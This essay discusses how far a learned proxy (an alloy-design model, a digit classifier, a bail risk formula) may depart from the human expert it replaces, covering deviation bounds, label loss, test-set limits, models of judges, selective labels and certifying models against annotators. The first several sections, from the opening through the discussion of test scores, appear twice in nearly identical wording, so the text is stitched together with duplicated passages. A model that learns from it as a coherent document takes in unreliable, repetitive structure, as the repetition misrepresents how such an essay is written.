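# How far a learned proxy may depart from the human expert it replaces

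## Learned proxies and the experts they replace

A learned proxy is a model trained to make a decision that a human expert used to make. Such models read handwritten numbers, rank candidate alloys and estimate medical risk. In *Algorithmic Assurance* (2018), Gopakumar, Gupta and colleagues asked how far such a model strays from the person it replaces, and they gave two cases. In the first, an algorithm takes over from a metallurgist who routinely chooses the elemental composition of an alloy to meet a target. They asked whether anyone can give assurance that the algorithm's composition differs from the metallurgist's by no more than a stipulated bound. In the second, an algorithm has learned to read digits, and they asked whether its error is acceptable under every visual variation through which a person could still read the digit correctly.

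The alloy question limits the size of a difference, and the digit question also limits the range of cases. The algorithm has to read any digit that a human can, but it is not at fault for failing on one that human readers cannot make out either. Answering the digit question therefore requires measuring people as well as the algorithm. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST, the collection of digit images on which researchers have compared classifiers since the 1990s, but a non-negligible fraction of the digits in the older USPS collection look unrecognisable to them.

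### Terms and notation

The gold standard is the decision or label against which one judges the proxy. It may come from an expert, a panel, a simulator or an experiment. Write a(x) for the expert's decision on a case x and A(x) for the proxy's decision on the same case. The deviation is then

f(x) = L(a(x), A(x)),

where L is a rule that turns a pair of decisions into the size of their difference. For numerical decisions Gopakumar and colleagues use the squared difference, (a(x) − A(x))². A stipulated bound b is a limit on deviation that somebody fixes before testing the proxy. The proxy stays within the bound if f(x) ≤ b for every case it may meet, or, what comes to the same thing, if its worst-case deviation (the largest value of f over all those cases) is at most b.

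The choice of L can determine whether a proxy passes. Suppose that x is a brief for an aluminium alloy, that the metallurgist answers with 6.0% zinc and the proxy with 5.7%, and that b is 0.25. The proxy fails if L is the absolute difference, which is 0.3, but passes if L is the squared difference, which is 0.09.

Digit reading fits the notation less well. A reader gets a single image right or wrong, so f is 0 or 1 and any bound below 1 forbids error. Gopakumar and colleagues therefore let x stand for a distortion (a given amount of shear and rotation) and f(x) for the error rate on images distorted in that way. A 5% bound on that rate makes sense, but it allows one wrong reading in twenty at every distortion.

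From here on, assurance means evidence, with its assumptions stated, that a proxy stays within a specified bound. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, define it more broadly, as a process that runs through the whole engineering life of a system and ensures outcomes that are, among other things, valid, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair. A proxy that faithfully copies an unfair expert would satisfy the first definition but not the second.

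### From the expert's judgement to the trained model

Learned proxies mostly come from supervised learning. Engineers give a program many examples, each pairing a case with the answer they want, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs are close to those answers. It then applies the same numbers to new cases.

Such a model can learn from the expert only through the pairs, and the answers in the pairs are seldom the expert's judgement itself. The expert's judgement leads to a recorded decision. The labels come from these records or, where records are few, from a simulator, and the model fits the labels. An invented example makes it easier to follow what is lost at each step. Suppose the metallurgist judges 6.2% zinc to be right for a certain brief, and the stipulated bound is an absolute difference of 0.3 percentage points.

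Her logbook rounds to the nearest half per cent, so it reads 6.0. Real records leave out more than decimal places. In *Ground(less) Truth*, a study of models that advise experts, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the information a model receives from the context only the human has. A physician may look at a test result that arrived minutes ago, and a social worker may weigh what a caller said by phone. In a smaller example, Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, shows the handwritten number 62985, whose last digit is ambiguous. A reader who can see how the same writer formed the 9 in the middle has reason to think the last digit is not another 9, and its label is indeed 5. A classifier that receives each digit as a separate image lacks that clue.

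The metallurgist's firm has logged too few decisions to train on, so its engineers tune a simulator to the log and use its outputs as labels. For this brief the simulator gives 5.8. Materials researchers do use simulators in this way, above all CALPHAD, a family of methods that calculate from thermodynamic data which phases (the physically uniform parts of an alloy) form at a given composition and temperature. *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model picks a starting alloy from a handbook and automated CALPHAD calculations refine it. The system predicted a yield strength of 771.90 MPa for its best titanium alloy, but when the team cast the alloy they measured 940 MPa. The standard settings leave out some of the mechanisms that strengthen an alloy, and even with a correction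 learned from handbook data, the prediction was about 18% too low. This alloy was stronger than predicted, but a single result doesn't show how often an alloy would turn out weaker.

Labels can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure when no simulator is involved. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (Guerdan et al., 2021) calls this mismatch the "construct gap" and gives the example of a model that predicts the cost of a patient's care when the physician is concerned with the patient's medical need.

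This link is fairly sound for digits. MNIST comes from forms on which Census Bureau staff and Maryland high-school students each had to write 130 digits, thirteen of each kind. NIST, the American standards institute that collected the forms, describes the classifications as hand-checked. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024), a critical study of standard datasets, counts the labels as reliable because the writers produced them in a dedicated form. But the labels record what the writer set down, while the 2018 question is about what a reader can make out. An image keeps its label however much an experimenter shears or rotates it. Gopakumar and colleagues had to drop the digit 9 from their test because a rotated 9 is easily confused with a 6.

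The last step is the model, which was trained on the simulator's labels and outputs 5.7. That is 0.1 from its label, well within the bound of 0.3, but 0.5 from the metallurgist's value, well outside it. The losses happened to be in the same direction here, so they added up. In another case they might cancel, and we can't tell which has happened from the gap between the model and its label alone.

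The 2018 study contains this kind of substitution. Its opening question is about a metallurgist, but its alloy experiment compares a neural network with Thermo-Calc, a proprietary CALPHAD program. The task also changes, because the network predicts phases, whereas the metallurgist chose compositions. The experiment measures how far the network departs from Thermo-Calc. Inferring how far it departs from the metallurgist would require a further argument about how closely the metallurgist and Thermo-Calc agree.

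A thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, which Guerdan and colleagues recommend under the name "Oracle Test", helps to distinguish the links. It involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and asking what concerns remain. Those concerns arose before the model did, so improving the model will not remove them.

### What training error and test scores measure

Training error is the model's deviation on the examples it learned from. It can be low just because the model memorized those examples. A program that stored every training case with its answer would have a training error of zero but could not answer a new case.

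For that reason, engineers withhold part of the labelled data from training and afterwards measure the model's error on this held-out test set. (A validation set is held out in the same way, though many engineers also use it to choose between versions of a model.) Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats the split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how far the field has come to rely on it, with new methods justified largely by beating the best earlier score.

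The method works well for ranking models, even after heavy use. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that the creators of the collection had never distributed. A version of LeNet-5, a classic digit-reading network, misread 0.82% of the public test digits and 1.08% of the rediscovered ones. The classifiers they compared stayed in broadly the same order, but the absolute error rate had drifted, and a stipulated bound concerns the absolute figure.

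The limit on how far a proxy may depart from the expert also applies to single cases, but a test score is usually an average. Wagstaff assembled five-digit ZIP codes from MNIST-style digits, each code in one person's handwriting. The best classifier misread 0.83% of single digits and 2.99% of the ZIP codes. Its ZIP code error rate ranged from zero in a Vermont sector to 8% in a Los Angeles one. In a sector of Colorado and Wyoming, it did worse than a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) whose national error rate was more than twice as high. Errors varied even more when the digits were amounts of money. On 10,000 artificial cheque amounts, the support vector machine's errors totalled $434,309.73, or about $43 a cheque, but its largest single error was $70,000.

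Even a large test set can miss the worst case. Gopakumar and colleagues treat the held-out cases as random draws from the space of possible cases and calculate how many are needed to find it. Suppose the deviation comes near its maximum only in a region one hundredth as wide as the whole space in each direction. With a single input, one draw in a hundred lands there. With three inputs, the region fills 0.01³ of the space, or a millionth, so it takes about a million draws on average to hit it once. A test set of 10,000 cases, the size of MNIST's, would miss it about 99 times in 100. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the draws cover the space evenly. Real held-out cases come from the same collection as the training cases, so if the collection omits a region, random splitting cannot put it in the test set.

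I think the average is a fair guide to how well the proxy will serve its users when cases arrive at random and errors are about equally serious, because cases from such a small region will rarely come up. Much of a post office's work may meet these conditions.

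## Learned proxies and the experts they replace

A learned proxy is a model trained to make a decision that a human expert used to make. Such models read handwritten numbers, rank candidate alloys and estimate medical risk. In *Algorithmic Assurance* (2018), Gopakumar, Gupta and colleagues asked how far such a model departs from the expert it replaces. In their first example, an algorithm takes over a metallurgist's routine task of choosing an alloy's elemental composition to meet a target. They asked whether anyone can give assurance that the algorithm's composition differs from the metallurgist's by no more than a set bound. In the second, an algorithm has learned to read digits, and they asked whether its error is acceptable under every visual variation through which a person could still read the digit correctly.

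The alloy question limits the size of a difference. The digit question also limits the range of cases, because the algorithm is only required to read the digits that people can read. Answering it therefore requires testing people as well as the algorithm. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that people recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST, the collection of digit images on which researchers have compared classifiers since the 1990s, but that a non-negligible fraction of the digits in the older USPS collection look unrecognisable to them.

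### Terms and notation

The gold standard is the decision or label against which one judges the proxy. It may come from an expert, a panel, a simulator or an experiment. Write a(x) for the expert's decision on a case x and A(x) for the proxy's decision on the same case. The deviation is then

f(x) = L(a(x), A(x)),

where L is a rule that turns a pair of decisions into the size of their difference. For numerical decisions Gopakumar and colleagues use the squared difference, (a(x) − A(x))². A stipulated bound b is a limit on deviation that somebody fixes before testing the proxy. The proxy stays within the bound if f(x) ≤ b for every case it may meet, or, what comes to the same thing, if its worst-case deviation (the largest value of f over all those cases) is at most b.

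The choice of L can determine whether a proxy passes. Suppose x is a brief for an aluminium alloy, the metallurgist answers with 6.0% zinc, the proxy gives 5.7%, and b is 0.25. The proxy fails if L is the absolute difference, which is 0.3, but passes if L is the squared difference, which is 0.09.

Digit reading fits the notation less well. A reader gets a single image right or wrong, so f is 0 or 1 and any bound below 1 rules out all error. Gopakumar and colleagues avoid this by letting x stand for a distortion, a given amount of shear and rotation, and f(x) for the error rate on images with that distortion. A bound of 5% then limits the error rate, so it still allows one wrong reading in twenty at every distortion.

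Assurance here means evidence, with its assumptions stated, that a proxy stays within a stipulated bound. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) defines it more broadly, as a process that runs throughout a system's engineering lifecycle and ensures outcomes that are, among other things, valid, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair. A proxy that faithfully copies an unfair expert would meet the narrow definition but not the broad one.

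### From the expert's judgement to the trained model

Most learned proxies come from supervised learning. Engineers give a program many cases, each paired with the answer they want, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs are close to those answers. It then applies the same numbers to new cases.

Such a model learns about the expert only from the pairs, and the answers in the pairs are seldom the expert's judgement itself. The expert's judgement leads to a recorded decision, and the model is fitted to labels that come from these records or, where records are few, from a simulator. To illustrate what is lost, suppose that the metallurgist judges 6.2% zinc to be right for a certain brief, and that the stipulated bound is an absolute difference of 0.3 percentage points.

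Her logbook records values to the nearest half per cent, so the entry is 6.0. Real records also omit context that the expert had. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that advise experts, distinguishes the information a model receives from the context only the human has. A physician may look at a test result that arrived minutes ago, and a social worker may weigh what a caller said on the telephone. In a smaller example, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) shows the number 62985 with an ambiguous last digit. A reader who can see how the same writer formed the 9 in the middle has reason to think the last digit is not another 9, and its label is 5. A classifier that receives each digit as an isolated image lacks this clue.

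The metallurgist's firm has logged too few decisions to train on, so its engineers tune a simulator to the log and use the simulator's answers as labels. For this brief it gives 5.8. Materials researchers do use simulators this way, especially CALPHAD, a family of methods that calculate from thermodynamic data which phases (the physically uniform parts of an alloy) form at a given composition and temperature. *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a calculation can differ from a measurement. In its system, a language model picks a starting alloy from a handbook and automated CALPHAD calculations refine it. The system predicted a yield strength of 771.90 MPa for its best titanium alloy, but the team cast the alloy and measured 940 MPa. The standard settings leave out some of the mechanisms that strengthen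 an alloy, and the prediction was about 18% too low even though the pipeline includes a correction learned from handbook data. This alloy was stronger than predicted, but a single alloy can't show how often others would be weaker.

Labels can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure even when no simulator is involved. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the cost of a patient's care, when the physician is concerned with the patient's medical need. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls this mismatch the "construct gap".

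This link is fairly sound for digits. According to Wagstaff, MNIST comes from forms on which Census Bureau staff and Maryland high-school students each had to enter 130 digits, 13 of each. NIST, the American standards institute that collected the forms, describes the classifications as hand-checked, and *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024), a critical study of standard datasets, rates them as more reliable than the labels of a well-known text collection. But the labels are based on what the writer wrote, and the 2018 question is about what a reader can make out. An image's label stays the same however much an experimenter shears or rotates it. Gopakumar and colleagues had to drop the digit 9 from their test because rotation makes it hard to tell from a 6.

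Finally, the model, trained on the simulator's labels, predicts 5.7. This is 0.1 from its label, well within the bound of 0.3, but 0.5 from the metallurgist's answer, well outside it. The errors happened to be in the same direction here. In another case they might cancel, and the gap between the model and its label is not enough to tell which has happened.

The 2018 study contains this kind of substitution. Its opening question refers to a metallurgist, but the alloy experiment compares a neural network with Thermo-Calc, a proprietary CALPHAD program. The network also predicts phases, whereas the metallurgist chose compositions. The experiment therefore measures how far the network departs from Thermo-Calc. Treating this as its distance from the metallurgist would require showing that the metallurgist and Thermo-Calc agree, and how closely.

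A thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, which Guerdan and colleagues recommend under the name of the Oracle Test, helps separate errors in the model's predictions from problems that existed before the model. The test is to list the concerns that would remain if the model predicted the label perfectly. No improvement to the model will remove those concerns.

### What training error and test scores measure

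Training error is the model's deviation from the expert on the examples it learned from. A low training error does not mean that the model will do well on new cases, because a program that only stored every training case with its answer would have a training error of zero.

For that reason engineers set aside part of the labelled data before training, called the held-out test set, and measure the model's error on it afterwards. They hold out a validation set in the same way, though many also use it to choose between versions of a model. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats the split between training and test data as the simple trick on which machine learning depends. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how far the field has come to rely on this split, with researchers justifying a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier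 score.

A test set can work well for ranking models, even after heavy use. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that the creators of the collection had never distributed. A version of LeNet-5, a classic digit-reading network, misread 0.82% of the public test digits and 1.08% of the rediscovered ones. The classifiers they compared stayed in broadly the same order, but a stipulated bound applies to the absolute error rate, which did change.

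The limit on how far a proxy may depart from the expert also concerns single cases, and a test score is usually an average. Wagstaff assembled five-digit ZIP codes from a set of handwritten digits, with each code in one person's handwriting. The best classifier misread 0.83% of single digits and 2.99% of the ZIP codes. Its error rate on ZIP codes ranged from zero in a Vermont sector to 8% in a Los Angeles one. In a sector of Colorado and Wyoming, it did worse than a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) whose national error rate was more than twice as high. Errors varied even more when measured in money. On 10,000 artificial cheque amounts, the support vector machine's errors added up to $434,309.73, or about $43 a cheque, but its largest single error was $70,000.

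Even a large test set can miss the worst case. Gopakumar and colleagues treat the held-out cases as random draws from the space of possible cases and work out how many would be needed to find it. Suppose the deviation comes near its maximum only in a region one hundredth as wide as the whole space in each direction. With a single input, about one draw in a hundred lands there. With three inputs, the region fills 0.01³ of the space, or one millionth, so it takes about a million draws on average to hit it once. A test set of 10,000 cases, the size of MNIST's, would miss it about 99 times in 100. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the draws cover the space evenly. Real held-out cases come from the same collection as the training cases, and if that collection has no cases from a region, random splitting cannot put any in the test set.

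When cases arrive at random and errors are about equally serious, as may be true of much of a post office's work, the average error is a fair guide to how well a proxy will serve its users, because cases from such a small region will rarely come up. The average is a weaker guide for alloys. A designer who asks a model for the strongest composition it can find is not sampling at random, and the search may lead directly to compositions whose strength the model overestimates.

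### The price of comparing everything

The sure way to find the worst case is to put every case to both the proxy and the gold standard, but there are too many possible alloys to do this. Yang and colleagues put the number of possible compositions at up to 10⁵⁰ for about twenty elements. Even on a short list, the comparison uses up the time that automation saved. Their system screened more than 43,000 compositions in under a week, and they estimate that the same work by hand, at 100 calculations a day, would take about two years. A metallurgist who checked every answer would still spend those two years, and would then have a complete table of gold-standard decisions that anyone could use instead of the proxy.

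People usually build these models to reduce the computation or experimental work needed. Engineers who use them in design call them surrogates, and *Comparison of derivative-free and gradient-based minimization for multi-objective compositional design* (2025) describes them as approximations to functions that otherwise take demanding simulations or experiments to evaluate. In *From MLIPs to Microstructure* (2026), an alloy-design study, a direct thermodynamic calculation at every grid point and time step would take too much computation, so the researchers calculate values for a grid of compositions in advance. The simulation then interpolates between those values without running the original calculation again.

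Human involvement drops quickly along such a pipeline. In *Machine-Learning-Guided CALPHAD Design of Ru-Stabilized BCC-B2 Refractory Alloys*, Peterson, Mahata and colleagues (2026) used random forests (ensembles of decision trees) to score 10,000 untested compositions in each round and sent only the highest-scoring ones to Thermo-Calc. They calculated 500 alloys in total and checked the first 20 by hand to confirm that the results were physically sensible.

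In the reviews of *Algorithmic Assurance* (2018) published by NIPS, one reviewer asks whether assurance might require more of the expensive expert labelling than training did, and whether that is unavoidable. *ALT-MAS* (Ha, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with the 2018 paper, offers a cheaper kind of test that estimates a model's performance from a small amount of labelled data.

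Gopakumar and colleagues (2018) compare a and A on only a few cases, choosing each where earlier comparisons suggest a large deviation or leave the most uncertainty. Any claim about the unexamined cases in between needs an assumption about how a and A behave there. Gopakumar and colleagues assume that both vary smoothly, so that neighbouring cases have similar deviations. That seems reasonable for a metallurgist who adjusts a recipe to a slightly different brief. It is less obvious near a composition at which a new phase suddenly appears, where a bound inferred from neighbouring cases could be badly wrong.

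## Whether the expert is the right standard

A limit on how far a proxy may depart from an expert needs a justification, because keeping to it takes expert time and may cost accuracy. The case for such a limit rests on three premises:

1. The expert's decision is the standard that the proxy should meet.
2. Departing from that decision does harm.
3. The people responsible for the proxy can limit the departure at an acceptable cost.

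If all three claims hold, whoever authorises the proxy should require a specified limit on how far it may depart from the expert. The claim that the expert is the right standard has the longest record of evidence against it, because psychologists have been comparing experts with formulas for more than seventy years.

### Models that beat the experts they copy

Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of expert judgement with statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A typical task was to predict, from test scores and grades, how faculty would later rate a graduate student. Trained people used their judgement, while the formula added up the scores and grades with weights fitted to past outcomes. The formulas generally did better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) searched the next 25 years of literature and found no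 study in which judgement beat the formula when both used the same codable information.

Those formulas had learned from outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a proxy that learns from an expert's decisions can do better than the expert. The study used 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, each diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a separate linear formula for each psychologist to predict their ratings from the 11 scores. The formulas did not use the diagnoses.

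The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas had one of 0.31 (1 would be perfect and 0 no relation). 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they came from. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. Boredom, fatigue and illness lead a psychologist to rate identical profiles differently on different days, and this random variation can only lower accuracy. A formula applies the same weights every time. An equation from earlier research on judgement separates this gain from what the formula loses:

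r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here r is the psychologist's accuracy, Rₛ is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them, and Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear formula for predicting them. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it includes the effect of any valid skill that a linear formula can't capture. The accuracy of the psychologist's formula is G·Rₑ. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with the formula raised accuracy by about 0.07 by removing variation in the ratings and lowered it by about 0.05 by losing nonlinear skill, for a net gain of roughly 0.03.

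The figure of 0.77 matters for a limit on deviation because the formulas deviated considerably from the psychologists yet were more accurate. A tight enough limit would have ruled out the better predictor.

Dawes compared Goldberg's result with four others. The figures are average correlations with the outcome. The random weights came from 10,000 formulas per study, in which only the direction of each item's effect was fixed in advance.

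| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis from MMPI scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

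Models of the judges beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better. It is therefore doubtful that the models succeed by extracting a good policy from inconsistent behaviour. According to Dawes, experts are good at choosing and coding the features to consider but poor at combining them. In one of his examples, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had virtually no correlation with survival time, but a formula using the features they had coded did predict it.

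Dawes knew of one published exception, in which the judges did better than models of them. Forty-three loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and on average they classified 74% correctly, against 72% for their models. Goldberg later reanalysed the data after rescaling badly skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models then beat their loan officers. The result can evidently depend on how the inputs are prepared. In a more recent meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) again found that models of judges were more successful than the judges, especially in studies with an objective criterion of accuracy.

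### Information and accountability

Dawes's claim covers only comparisons in which the expert and the formula use the same codable information. In practice, experts often have more. A physician who has seen a new test result, or a social worker who remembers a phone call, may be right to depart from a model that lacks these facts. A bound on how far the model may depart from the expert would then protect the patient or child from errors caused by the missing information.

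Extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision, however. In several of the comparisons Meehl reviewed, the clinician had more information than the formula and still did no better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, at hearings where a judge either requires cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which involves no deposit. A risk-assessment formula scores each arrestee on nine factors covering criminal history and age, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Following the recommendation automatically would have produced more misclassifications than leaving the decision to the judge, both for missed court dates and for new violent offences. The judge's wider view of the case may explain this, though the trial doesn't isolate its effect. The result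 also doesn't contradict Goldberg's, because the formula wasn't a model of the judge.

Accountability, apart from accuracy, is also a reason to keep the expert as the standard. A judge or a physician has to answer for a decision, and the person affected can ask for reasons or appeal. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that developers benchmark most automated decision systems for predictive accuracy, with no mechanism for holding anyone accountable for the results in use. Their examples include the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital warning system. In external tests it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. A limit on how far the model could depart from clinicians' judgments would at least have given hospitals a stated standard to hold the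 vendor to.

Accountability supports some limit, but that limit need not be measured against the expert. A hospital could instead hold a vendor directly accountable for missed cases of sepsis. Dawes goes further. He thinks it is unethical to prefer a less accurate judgement because a person made it, since the people affected deserve the best available decision. Goldberg recommends models of judges only where outcomes are unavailable, and would fit the formula to outcomes where reliable ones exist. In his data, the best linear formula correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the average model of a psychologist. The case for using the expert's decision as the standard is therefore strongest when outcomes are missing or when the expert knows something that is not in the data.

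### One expert, a panel or the outcome

So far "the expert" has meant one person, but a bound can also limit how far a proxy departs from a panel's consensus or from the true outcome. A proxy may be close to one of these standards and far from another.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the average psychologist (0.28) and the average model of a psychologist (0.31). A model of the averaged ratings reached 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the individual variation, so modelling had little left to remove, and the model lost some of the panel's nonlinear skill. If a panel is affordable, its average rating is usually a better standard than one member's rating.

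A panel doesn't remove errors that its members share. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020), a review of models of forecasters, describes a study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The experts agreed substantially with one another. A model of a typical expert correlated closely with their ratings but only weakly with the actual yield, apparently because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. The study did not report the experts' accuracy, but a proxy this close to the panel could easily stay within a limit on deviation from the experts and still predict yield poorly.

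Recorded outcomes avoid this problem but can measure the wrong thing. At a child-abuse hotline, call workers decide which reports deserve a home visit. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* describes models that predict whether a child will later enter foster care, as a measure of risk. Many children at risk never enter care because other help works. Call workers in the study treated as high-risk some cases that such a model scored low. Some of those decisions would count as mistakes if they were judged against foster-care records.

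The true outcome may also be another expert's opinion. The diagnoses in Goldberg's study rested on fuller information than the MMPI profiles, but they were still judgments, so his "accuracy" is agreement between psychologists who saw a profile and whoever made the diagnosis. The difference between opinion and outcome is clearer for the metallurgist. She prefers one composition and several metallurgists might settle on another, but a laboratory can cast either alloy and measure its strength.

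### When nobody sees the outcome

The premise that departures do harm needs evidence about what happens when the proxy and the expert disagree, because some departures correct the expert's mistakes. Dawes recalls that the Ann Arbor Veterans Administration Hospital stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg knew of a clinician who had ever outperformed it. If the clinicians who replaced it made more errors, but less obvious ones, the change reduced visible departures from expert opinion and harmed more patients.

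Records often can't settle such a question because the expert's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In Dane County, the judge decided 943 of the cases without seeing the formula's recommendation. In 195 of them, the formula recommended cash bail but the judge accepted a signature bond, and court records show whether those people later missed a court date. In another 89, the judge required cash bail against the formula's recommendation, and nobody can know what those people would have done on a signature bond.

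The data still limit how much better or worse the formula could be than the judge. An error here means giving cash bail to someone who would have attended court on a signature bond, or a signature bond to someone who would have missed court. When the judge and the formula agree, they make the same errors, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. If 39 of the 195 people missed court (an invented figure), the formula would have been right about those 39 and wrong about the other 156, and the judge the reverse, so the formula would have made 117 more errors. The 89 unseen outcomes could all count against the formula, which would raise the difference to 206, or all count in its favour, which would lower it to 28. The formula would therefore be worse by 3% to 22% of all cases, whatever the missing outcomes were. If 78 of the 195 had missed court instead, the range would run from 50 fewer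 errors to 128 more, and the records alone would not show which was better.

Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow a quantity to a range but can't fix its value. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range with a randomised trial in which the judge saw the recommendation only for a random selection of cases. Each group's error rate depends on an unknown quantity, the share of arrestees who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Random assignment makes that share the same in both groups, apart from chance, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels it out. The researchers could therefore estimate how recommendations changed the judge's accuracy without making assumptions about the missing outcomes, and they found no significant improvement. The formula alone decided no cases, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on how it compared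 with the judge. These bounds were still narrow enough to show that the formula made more misclassifications for missed court dates and new violent offences, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

For bail, this formula's departures from the judge did harm on balance. That result can't be generalized to other proxies, and the data elsewhere may be weaker. If hotline workers always screen out a certain kind of call, there are no outcomes for those calls, and no statistical adjustment can recover them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* proposes that the model learn from the workers' decisions where they seem to agree, and from outcomes elsewhere. This assumes that the workers agree because they are right, and the corn judges show why that is risky. A metallurgist's employer, however, can get the missing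 outcome by paying to cast the alloy she rejected.

### Bounding accuracy without the truth

Agreement among experts can also help assess accuracy when the true answers are unknown. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to set an upper limit on the average accuracy of human annotators and a lower limit on the accuracy of a model. If the model's lower limit is above the humans' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

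The upper limit rests on the fact that two annotators agree whenever both are right. If one annotator's being right makes another at least as likely to be right as usual, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Their rate of agreement is then at least that product too. Averaging over all pairs of K annotators gives

average human accuracy ≤ U = √[(1/K²) ΣᵢΣⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ)],

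where ℓᵢ is the label from annotator i and P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) is the rate at which annotators i and j agree. The sum includes each annotator paired with himself, for whom agreement is 1, and this makes U somewhat too high when K is small.

The lower limit on the model's true accuracy is L, the rate at which the model agrees with the annotators' combined label, for example their majority vote. This limit is valid if, on cases where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The model is then right on those cases more often than it repeats the annotators' mistake, so its true accuracy is at least L.

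Suppose five annotators label 10,000 cases, and every pair agrees on 80% of them. Of the 25 pairs in the sum, five are an annotator with himself and count as 1, so U² = (5 + 20 × 0.8)/25 = 0.84 and U is about 0.917. If the model agrees with the majority vote on 94% of cases, L is 0.94 and the model passes. To allow for chance in the sample of N cases, Xu and colleagues choose two margins, t and s, such that L − s = √(U² + t). They can then claim that the model is better with confidence of at least

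1 − exp(−2Nt²) − exp(−2Ns²).

With t = 0.015 and s = 0.0153, the confidence is about 98%. With only 1,000 cases and the same rates of agreement, no choice of margins gives a confidence above zero.

Xu and colleagues checked the assumptions on two artificial tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. In the colour task, a worker was right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another given worker was right. The condition on the model also held. But the models detected and counted the objects, so they probably had little chance to pick up the workers' mistakes.

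A proxy trained on experts' labels may well repeat the experts' mistakes. For example, a tenth of the cases in a yes-or-no task might be misleading. On those, each of five annotators is wrong 70% of the time and the model is always wrong. On the rest, each annotator is right 98% of the time and the model is always right. The annotators' errors are independent within each group of cases. The annotators' average accuracy is 91.2% and the model's is 90%. Yet the model agrees with the majority vote on 98.4% of cases, while U is only 96.9%, so the method would wrongly certify the model as more accurate than the annotators. The condition on the model fails here because the model is almost never right when the majority is wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers, where possible, to test for this kind of failure.

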